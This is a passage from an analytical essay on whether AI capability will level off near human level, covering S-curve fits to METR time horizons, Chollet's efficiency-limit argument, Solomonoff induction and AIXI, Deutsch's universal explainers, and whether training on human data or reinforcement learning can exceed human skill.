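| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 5 | 60 | 129 | 148 |

At *t* = 2 the curve with a limit of 100 is only 6% below the exponential, so someone whose measurements could be off by 10% couldn't tell the two apart. By *t* = 5 the difference is obvious, with the limited curve at 60 and the exponential at 148, but the limited curve is already past half its limit. The curve with a limit of 1,000 is still within 13% of the exponential at that point, so a higher limit takes longer to detect.

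METR's horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. At *t* = 4, the S-curve with a limit of 100 and the exponential still differ by less than a factor of two.

### An S-curve fitted to AI progress

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's 50% horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). Their fit put the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, at June 6, 2025, which had already passed. METR had considered an S-curve in its original paper and put the inflection point far in the future. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at the inflection point, so on this fit no future model could have twice the horizon of mid-2025.

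They also proposed a reason for the flattening. Since OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, companies have trained models to reason at length before they answer. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying "base" model:

*h* = γ₁ × *B* × (1 + γ₂ × *R*)

Here *h* is the horizon, *B* is the ability of the base model, and *R* is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning. Both *B* and *R* follow S-curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fit, the inflection point of *B* falls in November 2024 and that of *R* in June 2026. On this account, base models were already levelling off when reasoning arrived and kept the horizon growing.

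When the effects of several technologies multiply, their early growth rates add, so three that each grow like *e*^*t* can together grow like *e*^(3*t*). As each one flattens, the combined growth rate falls by that technology's share. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then at a falling rate, and flattens once the last component has passed its inflection point. A new technology would extend the growth if it arrived in time. A long exponential trend may therefore be a series of breakthroughs, each with its own limit, and the trend does not guarantee that another will follow.

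The statistical evidence is weaker. The simple S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential and 204 for the two-part model. But METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, while this comparison uses the horizon itself. On that scale, a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon counts 1,600 times as much as a 10% error on a 4-minute horizon, so the score mostly depends on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they tested each curve on the data they had fitted it to. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and their own model as an alternative to it. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though the stated aim in its abstract is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

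### The replies

The next models had longer time horizons than the forecast predicted. METR had published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, but the data set did not include it. That estimate was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Opus 4.6 followed in February at about 12 hours. Even METR's old exponential trend was too low by then. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 gives only 3.3 hours a year later.

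In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander gives the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The runners-up are forecasts, repeated year after year, that solar installations were about to level off, and United Nations projections that birth rates were about to stop falling. Alexander agrees that every exponential ends, but argues that it is a mistake to assume it ends just when somebody analyses it.

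For people who do not understand what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a trend that has lasted *T* years has an even chance of lasting another *T*. The chance that it ends within the next *s* years is *s*/(*T* + *s*). If the current era of AI began in 2019, *T* is seven years and the chance of a break within two years is 2/9, or 22%. But the result depends heavily on the starting date. METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024, and if that counts as a new trend, *T* is only two years and the chance of a break within two more is 50%. Lindy's law is a reasonable guard against calling a plateau too early, but it has little use beyond that.

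METR distrusts S-curve fits because, when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data produce very different limits. The same problem makes it hard to prove that growth will continue. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fitted four shapes to METR's results: an exponential, two kinds of faster-than-exponential growth, and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. Under the exponential, models complete month-long tasks half the time by September 2028, and under the faster curves they do so by November 2027 or January 2028. The curve that levels off almost never reaches that point. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the older data, back to 2019, favour an exponential or something slightly faster. When those data were added, the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

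The evidence since then favours continued growth rather than an inflection point in June 2025. It is a weaker test of the two-part model, because that model's forecast stays close to METR's old exponential until July 2026 and METR's original chart ends in May 2026. METR's newer tasks, published in November, showed some capabilities still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a general plateau by then.

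### What a fitted curve can say about a limit

Curve fitting can show that a trend has already bent if there are good measurements on both sides of the bend. It can also rule out limits that AI has passed, as Opus 4.6's results did for a ceiling of a few hours on METR's tasks. It cannot find a limit that is still far above the data.

Even a visible bend in the curve may come from the measurement. Whether a curve seems to flatten depends on the newest models, which are also the hardest to measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that when METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. There may also be similar stretches among tasks longer than those in the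 current suite. If so, horizons would jump or stall as models reached them, even if the models were improving steadily.

The inflection point also depends on the choice of axis. Ge and colleagues plotted horizons on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, the same S-curve has no inflection point, because its slope falls from the start, though too slowly to notice at first. Lewis likewise considers the graphs of the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's horizons essentially the same apart from the vertical axis. Chess ratings could be redrawn this way too, because a steady gain of 47 points a year means the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

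The limit in the S-curve fit is also unrelated to human ability. It is a number of hours estimated only from data on AI models. If the fit had been right, AI would have levelled off because reasoning training had stopped producing gains, and a new technology could have restarted the growth. Such a plateau would not show whether people are close to the best possible performance.

Forecasts of a slowdown are better when based on its cause. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) links the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which AI companies scaled up from a small share of their computing. That share can't keep multiplying once it is large, so the author expected slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027. Researchers can test this explanation against companies' spending on computing. If it is right, progress will slow at a certain level of spending, whether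 AI is then below human level or far above it.

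## Are people with tools already close to the best possible problem solver?

Forecasters cannot use a trend line to locate a limit far above the data, so anyone who expects a ceiling near human level needs another reason for it. The best-known reason is the efficiency limit, which François Chollet defends. He argues that intelligence is the efficiency with which a learner turns experience into skill, that this efficiency has a maximum, and that people are already close to it. Machines also have speed and memory, but he argues that people can get most of those benefits from computers and notebooks. If all of this is true, even a perfect AI would have little advantage over people with good tools.

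### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

Chollet published the definition in 2019. Skill at a task does not count as intelligence by itself, because a developer can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. A program that stored the right answer to every question would be highly skilled without having learned anything. Chollet therefore divides skill by what went into it. In simplified form:

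intelligence = average over tasks of (value × skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Value is how much the tester cares about the task, and skill is the level of performance the learner reaches. Priors are the relevant information the learner starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet measures both as fractions of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of that program that someone would still have to write if they already had the learner's starting state and the shortest program that handles every training example perfectly. If the solution to the training examples also works on the test, the difficulty is 0 and the task adds nothing to the score.

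Suppose two learners each start with 20% of the information in the shortest solution. The first absorbs the other 80% the first time it appears. The second has to see most things more than once, so the useful information it receives adds up to 180%. Adding the initial 20% gives denominators of 1 and 2, so the first learner scores twice as high on this task, other things being equal, although both end up equally skilled.

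The claim about a maximum comes from a later post by Chollet, which Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet wrote, "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder, where further improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. He described the extra speed and memory of machines as "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". Towell takes Chollet to mean that people are already near the optimum.

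The definition does little to support a ceiling, because people could be far below a ratio's maximum. The conclusion depends on the factual claims that people are near the maximum and that tools supply whatever else matters for solving problems. If people were at 5% of the maximum, a machine could be much more efficient than they are. And if tools were a poor substitute for a machine's speed and memory, people could learn perfectly from every observation and still be worse at solving problems than the machine. Chollet did not claim in 2019 that people were near the maximum, and wrote then that there was no a priori reason to think human efficiency was an upper bound.

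### What a perfect learner would gain

A learner's efficiency can be expressed as the number of observations the best possible learner needs to solve a problem, divided by the number this learner needs. If a person needs 100 observations and is 80% efficient, the best possible learner needs 80. If the person is 5% efficient, the best possible learner needs 5. Whether the room for improvement over people is marginal depends on this percentage, which nobody has measured for people in general.

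Needing even a fifth fewer observations can matter when they are scarce. If doctors have recorded only 85 cases of a rare disease, a learner that needs 80 cases can find the cause, but one that needs 100 can't. When more cases are easy to get, the better learner only finishes a little sooner.

The percentage also doesn't measure speed. Suppose a person needs an hour to think through each observation. We can then compare a perfect learner with a machine that is no more efficient than the person but thinks 1,000 times faster. The last column shows the wait if each observation also requires an overnight experiment and the experiments must run one after another.

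| Learner | Observations | Thinking time | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at 80% of the optimum | 100 | 100 hours | 100 nights |
| Perfect learner at human speed | 80 | 80 hours | 80 nights |
| Machine at 80%, 1,000 times faster | 100 | 6 minutes | 100 nights |

Speed matters far more than the last fifth of efficiency when thinking is the slow part of solving a problem, but efficiency matters more when experiments are the slow part. So even if the efficiency limit holds, AI could still solve many problems in a small fraction of the time people take.

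### The theoretical maximum

Towell identifies Chollet's optimum with Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. This method predicts the next symbol in a sequence by considering every computer program that could be producing the sequence. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−*k*), where *k* is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The method discards programs that contradict the data and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. After a long run of alternating heads and tails, a short program that keeps alternating will outweigh the longer programs that match the run so far but then break the pattern.

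The method has a guarantee against every possible rival. Suppose that the rival's program is *k* bits long. Because the vote includes this program with a weight of 2^(−*k*), Solomonoff induction always gives the full sequence at least 2^(−*k*) times the probability that the rival gives it. If we measure a predictor's loss as −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, then

total loss of Solomonoff induction ≤ total loss of the rival + *k*

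This holds for a sequence of any length, so the ideal learner can fall at most 1,000 bits behind a 1,000-bit program, even over a billion observations. If the program predicts every symbol with certainty, the ideal learner will give the correct next symbol less than a 50% chance fewer than 1,000 times, because each such prediction puts it more than one bit further behind.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) extends the bound to an ideal learner that starts with some background information. Only a rival whose program contains further information about the data can beat this learner by a wide margin. The result needs no assumption about how the world produces the data. It also fits Chollet's formula, in which such built-in information counts as priors and lowers the score.

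Solving problems also requires choosing what to do. The Legg–Hutter score covers this by placing an agent π in every environment μ that a computer could simulate, each with its own rewards:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over all the environments. *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At each step it uses Solomonoff's weights to predict what would follow from every possible plan, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It doesn't need to be told to explore, because it gathers information whenever that is likely to increase its later reward. Genewein and colleagues point out that a specialised agent may earn more reward than AIXI in some environments, but no agent has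 a higher weighted total.

Nobody can build AIXI or run Solomonoff induction exactly. Both require knowing which programs eventually produce the observed data, and no general method can determine whether a program that has run for a long time without output will ever produce more. A real computer can get closer by running more programs for longer, but with brute force the computation needed grows very rapidly for each equal step in intelligence.

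The theory establishes that a maximum score exists, but not how far below it people are. Nobody can compute a person's score or AIXI's. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Translating from one language to another takes a program of fixed length, so the choice of language hardly matters given unlimited data. But if the translator is 10,000 bits long, the choice can easily determine the result of a comparison based on the three or so examples in an ARC puzzle.

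The comparison also has to account for prior knowledge. An adult has a lifetime of experience and everything evolution built into the brain, and would beat an AIXI that had just been switched on. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which they would compare with an AIXI given the same training data. AIXI also has unlimited computing power, so its score could be far above anything physically possible. An AI could then be far better than people and still be far from the maximum.

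### Near the optimum at what?

Without a theoretical answer, the evidence has to come from how people perform. Towell accepts that people are close to the optimum in learning from few examples, citing their high scores on ARC. Those scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the organisers of ARC-AGI-2 kept only puzzles that people had solved. Chollet observed in 2019 that intelligence tests in general contain only tasks that people can do. Such a test can show that people beat a particular AI system, but not how much better than people a learner could be.

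The games in ARC-AGI-3 are more informative because they count actions. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) conjectures that the median person's number of actions is close to an efficient balance between speed and depth of exploration. It cites experiments in which people explored before committing themselves, chose informative tests and revised their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires. These experiments show that people resemble efficient explorers, but none measured how far people were from the best possible strategy.

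On simple tasks, it is easy to work out how far people are from the best possible solver. To find a number between 1 and 100 with yes-or-no questions, the best strategy is to halve the range each time, which never takes more than seven questions, so anyone who knows this strategy is already optimal. Chollet's own 2019 examples show that a small change to a task can take people far from optimal. When people see a few points on a map and have to find the shortest round trip through all of them, they come close to the best answer with little effort. When they have to find the longest trip instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They are also excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three and practically helpless in four.

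So people can be close to optimal at one problem and far from it at another that looks almost the same. Chollet attributed the difference to evolution, which gave the brain good methods for moving around in a mostly flat world. Towell builds a general objection on this, arguing that human learning suits the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few people or planning a few steps with a tool, but suits other problems badly.

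Towell also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which every problem-solving method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet used the same theorem to argue that no intelligence is general in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including a vast number with no pattern. In a world where all those problems were equally likely, a coin that had come up heads a thousand times would be just as likely to come up tails next. Our world is full of patterns, so some methods are more general than others.

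Yudkowsky illustrates this with three predictors. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which gives 5/6 after four heads in a row. The rule can learn how biased any coin is, but after a long run of alternating heads and tails it still predicts about 50%. A person learns the bias and also notices the alternation. A Solomonoff inductor would learn both, along with any other pattern that a short enough program could produce. Each predictor learns more kinds of pattern than the one before it, and loses little when the data are pure noise.

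This reply defeats Towell's use of the theorem as well as Chollet's. The theorem doesn't apply to the problems of one particular universe, so it can't guarantee that people are bad at the problems evolution ignored. But the route-finding results support the objection directly, without the theorem.

A problem can matter to people without being suited to human brains. A defender of the efficiency limit could count only tasks relevant to people, as Chollet did in 2019 when he said that a measure of intelligence needs a stated scope, but that would still include such problems. Doctors want to know how proteins fold, and mathematicians want to understand shapes in four or more dimensions. Chollet's own list of human weaknesses includes planning more than a few years ahead, which matters to almost everyone. The efficiency limit is therefore plausible for some kinds of learning from few examples,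 but the evidence doesn't extend it to research in general.

### Geniuses, chimpanzees and Go

Chollet's 2017 essay argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than people would design a still better one, and so on, until it left humanity far behind within a short time. The essay is sometimes read as a defence of a human ceiling, but Chollet allowed that civilisation as a whole might eventually create artificial brains more intelligent than a single person. Chollet argued that brains are not the bottleneck, because if they were, people with exceptional IQs would solve major outstanding problems, and in practice they don't. "We are our tools," Chollet wrote, arguing that most of our problem-solving ability lies in books, computers, mathematics and institutions.

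Yudkowsky, who considers even the gap between an average person and Einstein trivial, objected that people differ too little for this comparison to show what a very different brain could do. The same argument would also have ruled out human achievements such as rockets, since a chimpanzee could have noticed that even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build them and wrongly concluded that brains hardly matter.

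The chimpanzee comparison shows that better brains once made an enormous difference, so anyone who thinks they no longer would has to explain what changed. One possible explanation is language, which lets people build up knowledge over generations in a way chimpanzees can't. Our advantage may have come from crossing that threshold, after which better brains would add much less. This would fit the essay, but it is a further hypothesis about evolution that Chollet's evidence about gifted people doesn't establish.

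Chollet also argued that nothing we know of has ever designed anything smarter than itself. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) calls this circular, since it amounts to saying that something can't happen because nobody has done it. That seems right, as the same reasoning would have ruled out every first invention.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which had come out weeks earlier. It learned Go without studying human games, and in three days it far surpassed what people had learned over centuries. He saw no strong reason why a more general system couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning.

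But AlphaGo Zero was a poor learner by Chollet's definition. It played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, while a person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 219,000. The example shows that an inefficient learner can become far more skilled than any person when practice is easy to get, but it doesn't refute the claim that people learn almost as efficiently as possible. If that efficiency limit holds, it can restrict AI only on problems where useful experience is scarce or slow to collect.

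### Can a notebook replace working memory?

The second claim behind a ceiling is that tools give people the other advantages of machines. Towell considers this the weakest part of Chollet's argument. A notebook can store 500 variables, and a database can recall any of them instantly. But a person can think about only seven or so things at once, so they have to work through the relationships between the variables in small groups. Towell argues that, however good the notebook is, a person will miss a pattern that involves all 500 variables and can't be seen in any group of seven.

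A machine would produce such a pattern if it tossed 499 fair coins and then placed a 500th so that the total number of heads was always even. Any group of seven coins, or even of 499, would look completely random. Somebody who checked all of the roughly 1.5 quadrillion groups of seven would find no pattern.

But a person with a pencil can easily find this pattern by counting the heads one coin at a time, remembering only whether the total so far is odd or even. Ten even totals in a row would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. So Towell is wrong that working through a problem in small pieces must lose this kind of information. External tools can make up for a small working memory once a person knows which procedure to follow.

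The harder part is thinking of the procedure. Few people would think to check whether the number of heads is even without a hint. A mind that could consider all 500 coins together might notice more patterns like this, and a notebook does little to help people notice them. Towell's objection is more convincing as a claim about discovery than about what people can work out.

Towell's real-world example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which depends on many components interacting at once. Researchers with supercomputers worked on the problem for decades before AlphaFold. Towell says they failed because the problem was too large for human working memory, but we can't tell from the history whether that was the reason. They may have lacked good enough algorithms or data instead.

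AlphaFold also shows that Chollet's claim depends on which tools count. If people may use AlphaFold itself, then people with tools solved the problem, and the claim is trivially true. If they may use only earlier tools, a machine did much better than they did, and the claim is false in this case.

A person using a tool also exchanges information with it more slowly than a machine that has the tool built in. Genewein and colleagues expect that AI systems could have far larger working memories than people and read from and write to them much faster. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could exchange information with its own programs directly, whereas a person has to read a screen and type. Other people can also serve as external tools, but communicating with them is slow too. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against thousands of people, who coordinated on an online forum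 with four strong players to lead them. Kasparov won, which suggests that adding people does not help much when they can only share ideas through slow discussion. But this was only one game, and Kasparov was the best player in the world.

A small working memory may also have benefits. Towell thinks it forces people to compress what they know into simple models, and that this compression produces abstraction and theory. Genewein and colleagues report a similar argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who says people need rich internal models of the world and of each other because they take in and give out information very slowly compared with how much their brains process. Machines with fast connections might never need to develop such models. If so, a larger working memory could have drawbacks, and people might keep contributing abstractions that their tools lack. Genewein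 and colleagues reply that models trained on human data do seem to learn human abstractions to some degree, though they are unsure whether this is enough.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch has a different reason for thinking that no mind could be fundamentally superior to ours. In the 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. The argument draws on the theory of computation, in which a computer is universal if it can run every program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Even very simple machines pass this test. Deutsch thinks explanation works in a similar way, and that people are among the minds that can keep creating new explanations without limit. On this view, a superhuman mind could be faster or have more memory, but it couldn't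 grasp any explanation that people never could. People can also use computers to increase their speed and memory.

Even if this is true, people could still be far from the best possible problem solver. A home computer from the early 1980s is universal if it has enough storage. At a million operations a second, it would need about three trillion years for a calculation of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of a large AI training run. Universality concerns what is possible with unlimited time, but how good a problem solver is also depends on how fast it finds an answer, and whether it can do so within a lifetime. Deutsch's position is therefore compatible with an AI that does in an afternoon what would take humanity a thousand years.

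The claim that people are universal explainers is also separate from Chollet's claim, because universal explainers might need far more evidence than an ideal learner to find the right explanation. The step from universal computers to universal explainers is a conjecture too. A person can carry out every step of a program by hand without understanding what the program does, so being able to run any program doesn't by itself give someone the ability to understand any explanation.

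In some fields people can understand solutions they could not have found. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, wonders whether superintelligence in general will be like superhuman chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero plays better than any person, but people can watch its games and mostly see what it is doing. The alternative is a superintelligence that grows until people can't understand it at all. Towell believes AlphaFold is already an example, because no one can follow how it arrives at a protein structure, although laboratories can check whether the structure is right.

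Deutsch's argument gives some reason to doubt this second possibility, but no reason to think that people are close to the best at finding solutions. Sawin could strengthen the AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but no mathematician had found a disproof before the AI did.

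## Can a system trained on human work surpass it?

Even if problem solvers far better than humans are possible, AI could stop near human level because of how companies train it. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote. According to the training limit argument, this keeps them from going far beyond those people, much as a student who only copied a teacher could never surpass the teacher. But a language model learns from millions of people, which weakens the comparison.

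### Pooling what people know

Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 0.6³ = 21.6% of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single expert. With 101 such experts, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

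The gain depends on the experts making different mistakes. If they all learned from the same faulty textbook and always agree, the majority is right 60% of the time, however many there are. If their mistakes are independent but each expert is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three does worse than one expert, at 35.2%.

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, built a formal model of when an imitator beats the people it imitates. An imitator can do this in five ways, including by removing noise, as a majority vote does, and through specialisation. People mostly write about what they know, so an AI that predicts the typical answer will discuss water like a hydrologist and insects like an entomologist. This is less useful for horoscopes, which it will discuss like an astrologer.

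An imitator can also fill gaps between people. If one person knows the height of the land at the western end of a line and another knows it at the eastern end, a model that learns from both may estimate the height in the middle better than either person. It may also extend a pattern better than people can if its built-in assumptions fit the data better than theirs. It can also use knowledge that people have but can't put into words. For example, many people recognise a good summary more easily than they write one. Cunningham cites an experiment in which a model trained on human ratings wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, though it was unclear whether the human writers were trying to write what the raters wanted.

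Two of these routes, removing noise and combining specialists, can make a model better than the best single person across a range of questions. Cunningham's highest grade, "super-strong", requires the model to do at least as well on each question as the best person at that question. Only filling gaps, extending patterns or using unspoken knowledge could achieve this, and in 2023 Cunningham found no clear case of a language model answering a question that no person could. Artificial superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it, would have to meet a higher standard still, because a large group of experts can work out answers that none of its members knew at the start.

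### A chess model that beat its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested noise removal with chess. They took about a billion games people played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained small language models to predict the next character in a game's written record. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data included no board positions, rules or judgments of which moves were good.

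Such a model gives a probability to every possible next move, and its temperature setting controls how it picks one. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move as often as it predicts people would play it. Lower temperatures favour the most likely moves by raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to about 66%, and a temperature near zero makes it almost certain.

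The researchers proved that, in their idealised setting, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of its teachers, because its expected result is the average of theirs. In the three-expert example, it would be right 60% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it gives the most common answer, which amounts to a majority vote, and is right 64.8% of the time.

The chess models behaved as this predicts. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The first model was therefore about 500 points stronger than the best players it had learned from, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of roughly 95%. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Weak players often play sensibly until one serious blunder, but they blunder in different places, so the most common move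 in a position is usually not a blunder.

The third model did not surpass the 1500-rated players it was trained on. The researchers argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Stronger amateurs have misunderstandings in common, and a vote can't remove an error that most voters make. In support of this, they found less variety in the 1500 group's moves. But all three models ended up near 1500, so the small size of the networks may also have limited them.

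Either way, models reached only the level of a decent amateur through this kind of learning, well short of a master. The researchers say the effect is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to calling language models "imitators" because they learn to predict text, and predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Someone might multiply the primes 641 and 769 and then write, "492,929 is the product of 641 and 769." The writer only had to multiply, but a model that has read as far as "the product of" has to factor 492,929 to be sure of what comes next, which is harder. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper by reporting what happened, but a model that predicts this section from the description of the method has to infer the outcome of the experiment.

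Training penalises a language model for giving a low probability to the text that comes next. This objective sets no limit at human ability, so a model could keep improving its score long after it wrote as well as any person.

This argument defeats the simplest version of the claim that training on human work limits a model to human skill. But it shows only that training rewards superhuman skill, not that training produces it, and most text doesn't demand such skill. A model would also be rewarded for factoring the product of two 300-digit primes, but no amount of reading makes that easy.

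A model might also have learned something that doesn't appear in its ordinary answers. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on June 16, it would answer as an astronomer would, because that is the kind of answer that usually follows such a question. But given the opening "On June 16th Venus was observed to be", it might continue with the true position. To get the better answer, developers need some way to train the model to give it, such as rewarding correct answers.

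### Learning from results

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, relying entirely on the results of games against itself. It was given only the rules and started with random play. Its neural network suggested promising moves in each position and estimated who would win. A search program used this output to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the moves that the search had chosen and to predict who had actually won. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. After three days, the system won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

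Human work set no limit here, because the system did not train on any. But Go suits the method unusually well. A computer can play out any game exactly and tell who won. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, so the learner always has both wins and losses to learn from.

AI companies now use reinforcement learning on language models too, mostly with problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer can check. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and each attempt then gets a score relative to the group:

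advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempts score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the right attempts and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the wrong ones.

If all eight of a model's attempts at a problem fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a blind spot, because the model gets no signal from the problems that most require a new way of reasoning. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this difficulty because it played opponents of equal strength, which it always had a chance of beating.

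### Does this training add new reasoning ability?

If a language model can only learn from problems it already solves sometimes, reinforcement learning may just make it more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing "base" models, which had learned from text but not from rewards, with the same models after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

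The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

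Both changes can happen together because a model's attempts become less varied as they become more consistent. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems per attempt. Its chance of solving each one within 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92%. If training raises its chance per attempt to 50% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its average success rate on the first attempt rises from 1% to 25%, but its average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

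Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning does not take a model's reasoning beyond the bounds of its base model, though they left open whether much longer training would change this. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@*k* gives credit for lucky answers. Every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that both teams used, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if an AI judge also accepted the reasoning, the trained model did better than its base model at every *k* up to 1,024.

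Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the original result. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand. On one set of school-level problems, the base model had found at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 they checked. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

The two sides may have been testing different kinds of problem. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained tiny models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew what each model had seen. The first stage of training covered problems of 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning then made the models more reliable on problems of that length but didn't increase the number they could solve in 128 attempts. It did increase that number on longer problems, by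 up to 42%, when it used problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could already solve occasionally. Training on much harder problems didn't bring the same gains. Reinforcement learning also carried a skill over to a new setting when that setting made up 1% of the first-stage material, but not when it made up only 0.1%.

This would explain why Yue and colleagues found no gain on standard mathematics and programming tests, since base models have already been trained on a great deal of text about both subjects. It also suggests that a model could keep improving if it were trained on harder problems as it got better.

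### Longer chains and new methods

Solving longer problems with familiar steps is different from inventing a method. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) separated the two using arithmetic problems in which made-up symbols stood for numbers. In some problems, the task was to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to do by working forwards. In others, the result was given and the task was to find the starting number, which is easiest to do by working backwards.

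Models that had seen examples of both methods reached at least 95% accuracy through reinforcement learning, because they learned which method suited which problem. Models that had seen only the forward method levelled off at about 60%, and those that had seen only the backward method at about 50%. They needed the missing method to do better, but none of them discovered it. The models were small and the training runs fairly short, but the result clearly illustrates the training limit.

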